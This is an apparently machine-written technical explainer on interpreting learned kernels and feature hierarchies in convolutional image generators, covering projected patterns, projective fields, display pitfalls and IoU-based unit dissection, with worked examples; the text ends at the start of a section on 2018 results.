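# Interpreting learned convolutional kernels and feature hierarchies in generative networks

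## Convolutional generators and what a feature hierarchy would be

A convolutional generator is a neural network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. Its first layer produces a coarse grid of a few cells, later layers refine the grid, and the last layer produces pixels. Most of the trained weights are in small arrays called kernels. Researchers often describe these kernels as a hierarchy, with edges and colours near the pixels, parts such as eyes and noses further up, and whole faces or rooms at the top. That description combines several claims about the network, and good evidence for one may not support another.

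### From random numbers to pixels

For example, Xing, Wu and colleagues (2019) specify a small generator for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels in *Inducing Hierarchical Compositional Model by Sparsifying Generator Network*. Its random input, the latent vector, has 100 entries, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With the weights fixed, the same vector always gives the same image.

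The vector first passes through a dense layer with 51,200 outputs, each a weighted sum of all 100 numbers in the vector plus a constant, the bias. The network arranges these outputs as a 4 by 4 grid with 3,200 numbers in each cell. From here on, the data are arranged by height, width and channel. The grid of numbers in one channel is a feature map, and the numbers are activations. A "unit" here is one channel taken over all positions, as in *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018).

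Next comes upsampling. The network copies each cell into a block of 2 by 2 cells, so that the 4 by 4 grid becomes 8 by 8 without gaining any detail. The detail comes from the convolution that follows. For row *i*, column *j* and output channel *m*, a 3 by 3 convolution computes

$$y(i,j,m) = b(m) + \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1}\sum_{c} K(u,v,c,m)\, x(i+u,\,j+v,\,c)$$

where *x* is the incoming grid, *b* the bias and *K* the kernel. The same kernel applies at every position, so weights that help to draw a dark curve in one corner can help to draw it in any other. An activation function then acts on each result separately. Here it is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without it the depth of the network would be an illusion, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, and the whole stack would reduce to a single matrix.

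The network repeats upsampling and convolution until the grid has the size of the image:

| Operation | Output (height × width × channels) | Pixels under one cell | Layer number in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the latent vector | 100 numbers | whole image | 1 |
| Dense layer | 4 × 4 × 3,200 | 16 × 16 | 2 |
| Upsample, two convolutions | 8 × 8 × 512 | 8 × 8 | 3 |
| Upsample, two convolutions | 16 × 16 × 256 | 4 × 4 | 4 |
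| Upsample, two convolutions | 32 × 32 × 128 | 2 × 2 | 5 |
| Upsample, two convolutions | 64 × 64 × 64 | 1 | 6 |
| Convolution, tanh | 64 × 64 × 3 | 1 | 7 |

The tanh function at the end squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and a simple rescaling turns the three channels into red, green and blue. (The published network also keeps only the largest activations at four of these stages and sets the rest to zero, a constraint known as top-k sparsity. It leaves the shapes unchanged.)

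Each number in the first 8 by 8 map is a sum of 3 × 3 × 3,200 = 28,800 products, so nobody can tell what the raw kernel draws by looking at it. Researchers look instead at projected patterns, which are the contributions that single activations make to the image. Even before training, an activation in the 4 by 4 grid can change a large area of the image, while one in the 32 by 32 grid can change only a small area. Large patterns at the top of the hierarchy and small ones at the bottom are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the network learned anything.

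Many generators merge upsampling and convolution into one step. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, did this in DCGAN, which became the standard convolutional generator. Their operation multiplies the kernel by each activation, places the results two cells apart on a larger grid, and adds them where they overlap. It is now called transposed convolution, though many papers call it "deconvolution", a name Radford and colleagues considered wrong. *AffWild Net and Aff-Wild Database* (2019) describes the DCGAN generator as turning 100 random numbers into a 4 by 4 grid with 1,024 channels, then applying four layers with 5 by 5 kernels and 512, 256, 128 and 3 channels.

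### Three ways to train one

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), training adjusts the generator's weights to make the discriminator err, and after training, the generator makes images without the discriminator. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, introduced by Kingma and Welling (2013) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trains an encoder to estimate which latent vectors could have produced a given image and a decoder to rebuild the image from such a vector. The decoder then serves as the generator. A diffusion model trains a network to remove noise. In the version described in *iFSQ* (2026), training mixes data *x* with noise ε as *tx* + (1 − *t*)ε, and the network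 predicts *x* − ε. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps.

The first GANs used only dense layers, and according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), the change to convolution in 2015 made them far more effective. Early diffusion models were also convolutional, usually built on the U-Net, an encoder-decoder network that, according to *oboro* (2025), predicts and removes noise at each timestep. Transformers, which relate all regions of an image to one another at once, have since replaced U-Nets. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) attributes this to scaling, since quality improved predictably with computation for transformers but not for U-Nets.

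Convolution is still used in the last stage of image generation. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, and a VAE decoder turns the result into pixels. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, call the convolutional design of the most widely used of these decoders a legacy and propose transformers there as well. Some newer decoders are still convolutional. *Mage-Flow* (Microsoft Mage Team, 2026) introduces one that is convolutional throughout, and reports fidelity on a par with a leading public VAE at roughly one twenty-second of the decoding operations per pixel. *OctoSense* (2026), a system for robot perception, returned to convolution after a transformer decoder produced blurry images. The decoder in *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) has almost exactly the layout of the table above: a dense layer, a small grid,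 and repeated upsampling.

The claim that whole objects sit at the top of the hierarchy makes most sense for a generator that starts from a single vector. The decoder that Zheng and colleagues criticise starts instead from a 32 by 32 grid, with four numbers in each cell, and produces an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Each cell already has its place in the image, so the diffusion model has probably settled most of the layout before the decoder begins.

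### Which way is up

Here, upper layers are those nearer the latent vector, and lower layers are those nearer the pixels. Papers follow no common convention. Bau and colleagues count from the latent vector, so their low numbers are upper layers. In a GAN with 14 convolutional layers, they found many units that match objects and parts in layers 4 to 7, and units that match materials, edges and colours from layer 10 on. *Inducing Sparse Coding and And-Or Grammar from Generator Network* (Xing, Zhu and Wu, 2019) calls the latent side "top" and the pixel side "bottom", but numbers its feature maps from the top down.

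The AND-OR paper, the source of the table above, numbers layers in both directions. It starts from the latent vector in its specification but from the pixels in its figure of a face, where Layer 1 has small strokes and blobs and Layer 3 has facial parts. The switch is easy to miss because "Layer 3" happens to be the 8 by 8 map either way. If each of the figure's five levels corresponds to one grid size, as they seem to, then its Layer 1 is Layer 5 of the specification. Giving the grid size along with the layer number when reporting a finding would avoid this ambiguity.

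Classifiers add to the confusion because they run the other way, from pixels to categories. Most interpretability research has studied classifiers, as *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) points out, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. In a classifier, the layers near the input respond to edges and those near the output respond to objects, while a generator reverses this order. A classifier's activations are responses to an existing image, so a researcher can feed in a photograph and note which units become active. A generator computes its activations before the image exists, so the researcher has to sample latent vectors, record the activations they produce, and compare them with the resulting images.

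The two tasks also require different knowledge. *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (Yang, Shen and Zhou, 2019) observes that a sofa and a television are enough to identify a living room, but a network that generates one must also set the perspective, lighting and colours. Yang and colleagues studied this in StyleGAN, a GAN that feeds latent numbers into every layer, not just the first. They used ready-made classifiers to score its images for layout, scene category and attributes such as indoor lighting. They then shifted the latent numbers in the direction that should raise a given score, and scored the new images. Early layers mainly controlled the layout, middle layers the objects, and later layers the attributes and colours.

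They call this a semantic hierarchy. The finding is useful, but it describes an order of control, in which the features at one level need not be parts of those at another. Indoor lighting, for example, is not part of a sofa. The phrase "edges, parts, whole objects" describes composition, which the AND-OR paper defines most fully. In that definition, a scene is of one type or another (OR), and each type consists of several objects (AND). Objects divide in the same way into parts and subparts, down to primitives such as short strokes and blobs.

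### Five claims in one sentence

Xing and colleagues, in the sparse-coding paper, write that the kernels of their generator learn edges and colours, object parts, and whole objects "layer by layer". Radford and colleagues had claimed in 2015 that DCGAN learns a hierarchy from object parts to scenes. A sentence like this can mean any or all of the following:

1. The patterns that units contribute to the image are recognisable to a person.
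2. A unit's activation coincides with a particular part, across many samples.
3. The unit causes the part to appear.
4. Upper units produce wholes, and do so through the lower units that are supposed to be their parts.
5. Training produced the structure, so that it is missing from controls (the same inspection of, say, an untrained network) and returns when someone repeats the training.

In a hypothetical network that generates faces, a researcher passes one activation of unit 12, in the 8 by 8 layer, down to the pixels and gets a pattern that clearly looks like an eye. But across a thousand generated faces, unit 12 is active on cheeks, hair and background as often as on eyes, and in those places other units cancel its contribution. The researcher therefore learns almost nothing from the pattern about how the network produces eyes.

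Now suppose that unit 12 is active on the eyes, and hardly anywhere else, in nearly every face. The researcher sets it to zero, and the eyes don't change. The kernels below give unit 12 tiny weights, and other units produce the eyes. Unit 12's eye pattern was visible only because the researcher had stretched the contrast for display. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit can correlate strongly with an object in the output without causing it.

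Suppose instead that unit 12 does cause eyes. Setting it to zero removes them, and forcing it to a high value over a cheek makes an eye appear there. Two other units produce the nose and mouth. In the 4 by 4 layer above, unit 7 has a pattern like a whole face, and switching it off removes the face. The activations of the eye, nose and mouth units stay exactly the same, and the face disappears because other lower units fill the area with background. The network therefore has a unit for the whole face and units for its parts, but the whole-face unit does not act through the part units.

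Researchers most often leave this claim untested. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualises features from a single layer of a diffusion U-Net and identifies tracing concepts from layer to layer as the most productive next step.

Suppose the route in the invented network is the right one. Switching off unit 7 also turns off the three part units, and holding those three at their old values keeps the face in place, so the network does compose its faces. The researcher then trains the same architecture five more times from new random starting weights. These networks produce equally good faces, but none has a unit that draws eyes or anything resembling the chain from unit 7, so the arrangement was an accident of the first run. (Channel numbers change between runs, so the researcher has to look for units that do the same job.) A control could also defeat the claim. In this control, the upper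 layers keep their random starting weights and only the lower layers train. If every face in the data has its eyes in the same place, the lower layers might learn to draw eyes wherever the fixed upper layers happen to send activity, and the same chain would appear even though its upper half was never trained.

The claims are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. A unit can cause eyes to appear even though its own pattern looks like a smear, if the eye forms only in combination with other units' contributions. The question about training applies to each of the other four claims separately, since a recognisable pattern may also appear among random features.

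The DCGAN paper provides better evidence for some items on the list than for others. Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes around windows by hand in a set of 150 generated bedrooms. They fitted a logistic regression to predict, from the feature maps of the generator's second-highest convolutional layer, whether a position lay on a window, and then removed all 200 maps with positive weights. In new samples, other objects replaced most of the windows. This is fair evidence that the 200 maps together cause windows, though 200 is a large number to remove at once. The experiment does not test whether the generator builds a bedroom from units for windows and beds. Radford and colleagues compared trained features with random ones only in the discriminator.

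## Turning a kernel into a picture

A researcher can plot the kernels of a generator's last layer directly, because that layer's output is colour. In the AND-OR generator, each of the 64 channels that feed this layer has its own 3 by 3 patch of coloured pixels, which can hold little more than an edge or a spot. In the sparse-coding paper, Xing and colleagues trained a shallower generator with two convolutional layers. Its last kernels start from a 4 by 4 grid, and each covers a large piece of the face. When plotted, they look like eyes, noses, mouths and chins.

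Plotting kernels in colour fails further up the network, where neither the input nor the output channels are colours. For example, the first convolution in the AND-OR generator's 16 by 16 stage connects 512 channels to 256, which gives 131,072 separate 3 by 3 grids of weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, suggest compressing the hidden channels into three components and showing those as red, green and blue. They recommend this as a quick check that the kernels have some spatial structure, but concede that it reveals little about what the weights do in the network as a whole. With only nine weights per kernel, there is also little spatial structure to see.

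Researchers therefore use projected patterns. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did something similar for classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They set all but one activation in a layer to zero, then passed the remaining one back to the pixels through a second network that ran the layers in reverse. A generator doesn't need a second network because its own lower layers already lead to the pixels.

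### Passing one activation down

If the lower layers only computed weighted sums, the separate contributions of each activation would add up to the image. ReLU and top-k sparsity break this, because whether they keep or delete a value depends on everything that went into it. Xing and colleagues get around this by fixing one sample. They run the generator on a given latent vector and record which values were kept at every layer as a mask, with ones for the kept values and zeros for the rest. For that sample, multiplying by the mask gives the same result as applying ReLU and top-k, and the multiplication is linear because the mask is fixed.

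Let *x* hold all the activations in the chosen layer, and suppose that three convolutions separate it from the pixels. Write each convolution, together with any upsampling before it, as a matrix *W* with a bias *b*, and each stored mask as a diagonal matrix *D*. The image before the final tanh is then

$$y = W_3 D_2\,\big(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3$$

Multiplying out separates the part that depends on *x* from the part that does not:

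$$y = M x + c, \qquad M = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1, \qquad c = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3$$

If *K* activations in the layer are non-zero, with values $s_1, \dots, s_K$, then

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j\, M e_j + c$$

where $e_j$ has a one at the place of activation *j* and zeros elsewhere. The image-sized array $M e_j$ is the projected pattern, and $s_j$ is its coefficient. The finished image is tanh(*y*).

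In practice the steps are these:

1. Draw a latent vector, run the generator, and store the activations of the chosen layer, all the masks below it, and the image before tanh.
2. Set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one.
3. Run the lower layers without their biases, multiplying by the stored masks instead of applying ReLU and top-k.
4. Stop before tanh, and divide by the activation's value to get its pattern.
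5. To get *c*, run the lower layers once more with the whole chosen layer at zero, the biases switched on and the masks unchanged.
6. Add up all the contributions and *c*, and compare the total with the stored image. The two should agree to within rounding error.

The last step takes little computation and catches most programming mistakes. The pattern is also the derivative of the pre-tanh image with respect to the activation, so any software that computes derivatives can produce it without handling the masks explicitly. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor (often 0.2) instead of setting them to zero, so its mask holds that factor in place of zero.

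### The same unit can give different pictures

The masks belong to one sample, and so does the pattern. A very small network is enough to show this. Two upper activations, *a* and *b*, feed two lower units:

$$h_1 = a, \qquad h_2 = 2b - a$$

Each lower unit passes through a ReLU, and the resulting values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ scale the fixed patterns $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the image. There are no biases.

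| *a* | *b* | $h_1$ after ReLU | $h_2$ after ReLU | Image | Contribution of *a* | Contribution of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | $2p_1$ | $2p_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $2p_1 + 2p_2$ | $2p_1 - 2p_2$ | $4p_2$ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | $2p_1$ | $2p_1$ | 0 |

When *b* is 0, $h_2$ is −2 and the ReLU sets it to 0, so *a* reaches the image only through $p_1$. When *b* is 2, $h_2$ is positive and its mask is 1, so *a* also subtracts $2p_2$ from the image, while *b* adds $4p_2$. The activation *a* and all the weights are the same in both samples, but the pattern *a* produces has changed from $p_1$ to $p_1 - p_2$. If $p_1$ were an eye and $p_2$ an eyebrow, the same activation would add an eye to one face, and an eye with a negative of an eyebrow to the other.

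Han, Lu and colleagues (2016) describe the general case in *Alternating Back-Propagation for Generator Network*. The ReLUs divide the space of latent vectors into many pieces. Within a piece, no ReLU switches on or off, and the generator is an ordinary linear model with an overall bias. Both the patterns and the bias change across a boundary. Han, Lu and colleagues call the result a "reconfigurable basis". Top-k adds another source of change, because a lower unit stays active only if its value is among the k largest of the units it competes with. It can drop out when another unit's value rises, even if its own input stays the same.

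A kernel's picture depends on the sample in every layer except the last, where only tanh follows the convolution. In the AND-OR generator, even an activation in the 32 by 32 grid passes through two ReLUs before the last convolution. A single picture labelled "unit 12" is therefore incomplete without the sample it came from, and it is better to show pictures from a handful of samples for each unit.

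Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues met the same problem in classifiers in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). Zeiler and Fergus's method has to record where the largest value lay in every pooling region for each image. Springenberg and colleagues pointed out that the resulting picture therefore depends on that image and does not directly show what the unit learned. Their own classifier had no pooling, so they tried the method without an image. They obtained clear patterns for the first three layers, but nothing sharp or recognisable in higher layers.

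Without the masks, setting the other activations to zero and running the rest of the generator as usual can produce pictures that don't add up to the image. In the second row of the table, this gives $2p_1$ for *a* alone and $4p_2$ for *b* alone, but their sum, $2p_1 + 4p_2$, is not the image. The ReLU acts on each signal separately, so the subtraction between them is lost. If the network has biases, the full bias also appears in every picture.

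The older classifier pictures have a related flaw, because their sharpness can come from the method used to make them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that Zeiler and Fergus's reversed network is equivalent to taking a derivative except at the ReLUs, where it deletes negative values of the backward signal instead of blocking the signal wherever the unit was inactive on the forward pass. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) attributes the sharpness to that deletion, combined with the network's local connections. According to its analysis, the pictures partly recover the input image and do not display the learned weights.

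Stored masks may cause a milder form of this in generators. A face's masks record where other units were active, so they can contain the outline of the face, and a pattern passing through them may pick up some of it. One test is to pass the same activation through a different sample's masks.

The third row of the table shows another limit. With *b* at 0.5, the contribution of *a* is $2p_1$, which is the entire image. But removing *a* raises $h_2$ from −1 to 1, which passes through the ReLU, so $p_2$ appears instead of a blank image. A projected pattern describes what an activation contributed while everything else stayed in place, and removing the activation can change the image in a different way.

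### Where the bias goes

The derivation above left *c* as a separate image. In the sparse-coding paper, Xing and colleagues wanted to write the image as a sum of patterns with nothing left over, so they divided the bias equally among the *K* activations. Each contribution then includes *c*/*K*, and dividing by the coefficient gives the pattern

$$B_j = M e_j + \frac{c}{K s_j}$$

The sum is still correct, but the pattern now depends on the number of active units, *K*, and the size of the activation, neither of which is part of the unit's weights. If *c* is 0.8 at some pixel and *K* is 8, each activation's share is 0.1. For an activation of 2, the bias adds 0.05 to the pattern at that pixel. For an activation of 0.1, it adds 1, which could easily outweigh the kernels' contribution. With 80 active units instead of 8, these amounts fall to 0.005 and 0.1.

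This matters most when comparing a sparse generator with an ordinary one. The sparse generator has a small *K*, so each of its patterns receives a larger share of *c*. And *c* is not necessarily a flat colour, because the biases pass through the masks and can pick up the shape of the sample. In a generator of faces, *c* might look like a faint face. Every pattern from the sparse network would then contain a visible trace of that face, and would look more meaningful for that reason alone. It is safer to plot $M e_j$ without any bias and show *c* once, as a separate picture.

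For projections through several layers, the published formula, read literally, divides the last layer's bias by the number of active units just above the pixels, even when the patterns come from a higher layer. The shares then add up to the whole bias only if both layers have the same number of active units. Dividing the accumulated *c* by the number of activations being projected avoids this error.

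### How large a pattern can be before any training

The projective field of an activation is the set of pixels it can affect, and its size follows from the architecture alone. Nearest-neighbour upsampling doubles the width of the affected area. A 3 by 3 convolution adds one cell on each side. In the AND-OR generator of Xing and colleagues, every stage upsamples once and then convolves twice, and the last stage is followed by one more convolution that produces the colours. For an activation at the output of a stage, away from the border, the widths are:

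| Grid of the activation | Width after each upsampling and each group of convolutions | Final width in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1 → 2 → 8 | 8 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 → 2 → 6 → 12 → 18 | 18 |
| 8 × 8 | 1 → 2 → 6 → 12 → 16 → 32 → 38 | 38 |
| 4 × 4 | 1 → 2 → 6 → 12 → 16 → 32 → 36 → 72 → 78 | 78, cropped by the image |

The image is 64 pixels wide, so no cell in the 4 by 4 grid can use its full 78 pixels. The four central cells cover 63 by 63 pixels, nearly the whole image, and a corner cell covers 47 by 47, a little over half of it. Cropping also affects the 8 by 8 grid, where only the 16 central cells have the full 38 by 38.

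So the patterns can grow from specks to the size of whole faces without training. Training can determine what the patterns show and make them larger or smaller than the architecture alone would.

That size is smaller than the table suggests, because an activation does not affect all the pixels in its field equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed this for classifiers in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by counting paths. Many routes through the layers connect a unit to a pixel near the centre of its field, but very few lead to the edge. If the weights are equal, the number of routes falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve. If the weights are random with mean zero, the variance of the influence has the same shape. The width of the bell grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows linearly.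 *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the forward direction, which is the one that matters in a generator. With uniform kernels, each layer spreads a single active pixel over its neighbours, as diffusion would, and after *k* layers the result approaches a bell curve whose width is the square root of *k*.

Both results concern plain convolutions, but routes can be counted the same way in a network with upsampling. If we follow one channel per layer, exactly one route leads from an interior activation in the 8 by 8 grid of the AND-OR generator to the corner pixel of its 38 by 38 field, while about 1.3 million lead to a pixel at the centre. The central 24 by 24 pixels receive 93 per cent of the routes. Random weights should therefore produce a blob of speckle that is strong in the middle and too faint to see near the edge.

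Pattern size is therefore of some use as evidence. Xing and colleagues place the eyes of their example face in the 8 by 8 grid. An eye in a 64-pixel face is perhaps a dozen pixels across, much less than 24. If a pattern from that grid contains an eye and almost nothing around it, training must have made the weights cancel or vanish over most of the area that the activation could reach. A pattern that fills its blob doesn't need this explanation. Patterns should be compared with those measured in an untrained copy, because training can also have the opposite effect. Luo and colleagues observed that the effective fields of classifiers grew during training.

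### Choices in the display

Patterns are arrays of positive and negative numbers, so displaying them requires a rule for converting numbers to colours. The most common rule scales each pattern separately, making its largest value white and its smallest black. A pattern that peaks at 0.01 then looks as vivid as one that peaks at 1. Using a common scale for all the patterns in a layer, or printing the peak value beside each one, shows the difference. It also matters whether the picture shows the pattern itself or the pattern times its coefficient, because a strong pattern with a tiny coefficient contributes almost nothing to the sample.

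The network adds up the contributions to a pixel before applying tanh. Some people apply tanh to each contribution separately, to bring it into the normal range of pixel values, but the results then don't add up to the pixel's value. Two contributions of 1 at the same pixel give tanh(2), about 0.96, whereas applying tanh to each and then adding gives 1.52, which is not a possible pixel value.

Clipping negative values hides much of what a unit does. In the small network above, it would make $p_1 - p_2$ look like $p_1$ wherever the two patterns don't overlap, hiding the subtraction. Displaying zero as mid-grey keeps both signs visible. For the AND-OR figures, Xing and colleagues write only that one can follow the sparse connections and visualise the kernels along the way. They don't specify how they treated signs, scale and bias, although their released code may show this.

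Averaging a unit's patterns over samples gives a steadier picture, but the result may be a pattern the unit never produced. The average of *a*'s two patterns is $p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}p_2$, which matches neither. Averaging the sizes of the values, or only the positive values, shows only where a unit has influence. For classifiers, *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) sums only the positive derivatives over many images and gets a clean, smooth map. One would expect a smooth map from this procedure whatever the individual patterns look like. These maps are useful for measuring the size of a field, but not for deciding whether a unit draws eyes.

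Some of the texture in a pattern may also come from the upsampling. In generators that use transposed convolution, such as DCGAN, the stamped copies of the kernel overlap, and Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) explain in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that the overlap is uneven whenever the kernel width isn't divisible by the spacing between stamps. With kernels of width 3 placed two cells apart, some positions along a line receive twice as many contributions as their neighbours. In two dimensions, some positions receive up to four times as many as others, which produces a checkerboard. By the same arithmetic, positions under DCGAN's 5 by 5 kernels receive 9, 6 or 4 contributions, so the largest count is 2.25 times the smallest.

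A network could in principle learn weights that even this out, but Odena and colleagues found that this is difficult in practice. They also found the checkerboards in untrained generators with random weights. Transposed convolution in the last two layers gave artefacts that repeat every two and every four pixels, and using it only in the last layer left just the two-pixel ones. The artefacts disappeared when they replaced it everywhere with nearest-neighbour upsampling followed by convolution, the design that the AND-OR generator uses.

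In a projected pattern, a single activation in the layer directly above the pixels produces one copy of its kernel, so nothing overlaps. The checkerboard comes from overlapping kernels and can first appear one layer higher. Odena and colleagues note that the artefacts are worst in unusual colours, because the biases supply the average colour and the kernels supply only the departures from it. A pattern projected without biases consists entirely of these departures, so the checkerboard may well be plainer there than in finished images. A regular texture with a period of two or four pixels is therefore weak evidence of a "fabric unit", especially since an untrained copy of the generator will often show the same grid.

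The discriminator can also cause checkerboards. In one experiment, the generator's design neither favoured nor discouraged them. Strong two-pixel artefacts appeared when the discriminator's first layer moved its kernel two pixels at a time, but they were very mild when that layer used an ordinary convolution. Such a texture would be missing from the untrained copy, yet would still have nothing to do with the content of the images.

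### Multiplying the weights instead

To avoid the dependence on samples, one can ignore the ReLUs and multiply the kernels of successive layers together, which gives a single fixed picture for each unit. Voss and colleagues call the result "expanded weights". They usually compute it as a derivative, replacing every non-linear operation with the closest linear one.

In the small network above, multiplying the weights gives *a* the pattern $p_1 - p_2$ for every sample. This is correct when *b* is 2, but when *b* is 0 it includes a negative $p_2$ that the ReLU removed. The method can also miss a pattern that a unit does produce. Suppose two lower units compute $a - b$ and $b - a$, and after their ReLUs both add the same pattern *p* to the image. The image is then $|a - b|$ times *p*. Multiplying the weights gives *a* the pattern $p - p = 0$, although *a* can produce a strong *p* when *b* is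 0.

Voss and colleagues found a real case of this in InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some units detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine-texture detectors two layers earlier excite such a unit in some images and inhibit it in others. The two effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the units wrongly appear unconnected. For these cases, Voss and colleagues recommend computing the derivative for particular examples, as the stored masks do in a generator.

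They also noticed that expanded weights across many layers tend to form smooth shapes, which they compared to electron orbitals. They were unsure how to interpret these shapes but thought they hinted at rich spatial structure. Path counting suggests that repeated convolution would produce some of the smoothness by itself, so it would be worth examining an untrained network here too.

A large product of weights may also connect two units that never affect each other on real data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a measured example from text rather than images. It multiplies out the connections between the inputs, internal features and outputs of a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which gives about 331 million weights. For the text fragment "IN", the largest direct weight favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the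 training data. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on the output barely changed the model's performance, and a weight's size was a poor guide to its effect. An upper unit in a generator could similarly have a large weight to a lower unit that is never active at the same time. The upper unit's expanded weights would include the lower unit's pattern, while a projection through stored masks would leave it out.

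## Matching feature maps to parts and objects

A projected pattern shows what one activation adds to one image. To find out whether a unit is active on eyes in general, a researcher can examine its feature maps across many images, without projecting activations down to the pixels.

### Looking at maps and top samples

The quickest method is to run the generator on one latent vector and plot every channel of a layer as a small grey picture. For the 8 by 8 stage of the AND-OR generator, this gives 512 pictures of 64 cells each. The grid shows which units are inactive, which are active everywhere, and which are active only along the image border. It reveals little about content, because each cell covers 8 by 8 pixels and a bright cell in the upper left of a face could correspond to the eye, the eyebrow, or that position in the picture. More samples help only if the object's position varies between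 them. In a set of aligned faces, the eyes always fall in the same few cells, so a unit that is active there in every image will seem to track eyes regardless of what it represents.

Researchers usually generate about a thousand images, sort them by a unit's highest activation in each, and look at the first ten or twenty with the active region highlighted. In 2018, Bau and colleagues used these top-activating samples to find units associated with visible flaws in the images. Picking out 20 such units from a layer of 512 took about ten minutes.

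Top samples are good for suggesting a label but poor for confirming one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that judging a label by top samples measures the share of strongly active samples that contain the concept. In their example, a unit is active on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, because every active picture shows an animal that is also a pet. Intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together, also counts the animals on which the unit stays inactive, so "pet" scores 1 and "animal" scores 0.5.

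Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 measures on units from image classifiers and language models. They took a correct concept's labels and either deleted half at random or added an equal number of false ones. A sound measure's score should drop in both cases. The share based on top samples never dropped when they added false labels. IoU dropped for about 94 per cent of units after the deletions and for nearly all after the additions, so it was one of five measures that passed. They didn't test generators, but the same problem should occur there because it comes from how the measures count.

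### From a feature map to a score

GAN Dissection replaces the human viewer with a segmenter, a separate network that assigns classes to the pixels of an image. For one unit and one concept, say "sofa", the procedure is:

1. Generate an image and store the unit's feature map.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the image.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map is above a threshold.
4. Run the segmenter on the image and mark the pixels it classes as sofa.
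5. Count the pixels that carry both marks, and those that carry at least one.
6. Repeat for many latent vectors, average each count, and divide the first average by the second.

If *A* is the region where unit *u* exceeds its threshold and *S* is the region of concept *c*, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cup S_c|}$$

Because the averaging comes before the division, a large sofa counts for more than a small one. An image without a sofa still lowers the score if the unit is active in it.

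For each pair of unit and concept, Bau and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest information quality ratio, *I*/*H*, on a separate set of images. The ratio depends on two yes-or-no facts about each pixel: whether the unit is above the threshold, and whether the pixel belongs to the concept, such as a sofa. The mutual information *I* measures how much knowing one fact reduces uncertainty about the other, and the joint entropy *H* measures the total uncertainty about the pair. The ratio is 0 if the two facts are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

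Here is an invented map, already enlarged to an image of 4 by 4 pixels:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.0 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 2.1 & 1.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.9 & 2.4 & 2.0 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 1.1 & 0.3 & 0.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sofa covers six pixels, the last three in the second row and the last three in the third. With a threshold of 1, five pixels are active: 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.1. Four of them lie on the sofa. The two regions together cover 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 pixels, so the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. Other thresholds give other scores:

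| Threshold | Active pixels | Active and sofa | Active or sofa | IoU | *I*/*H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

At a threshold of 1.5, four pixels on the sofa are active, two on the sofa are inactive, and the other ten are neither active nor on the sofa. This gives *H* = 1.30 bits and *I* = 0.47 bits, so *I*/*H* is 0.36, the highest ratio in the table. The IoU also peaks at this threshold, but the two measures can disagree. A unit that is active everywhere except on the sofa has a ratio of 1, because each region determines the other, but an IoU of 0. The procedure therefore misses units that mark an object by switching off.

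### The matches of 2018

Bau and colleagues applied this to Progressive GANs, which learn to make small images first and then larger ones. The segmenter recognised 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. They also split each object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves, which gave them more "part" labels.

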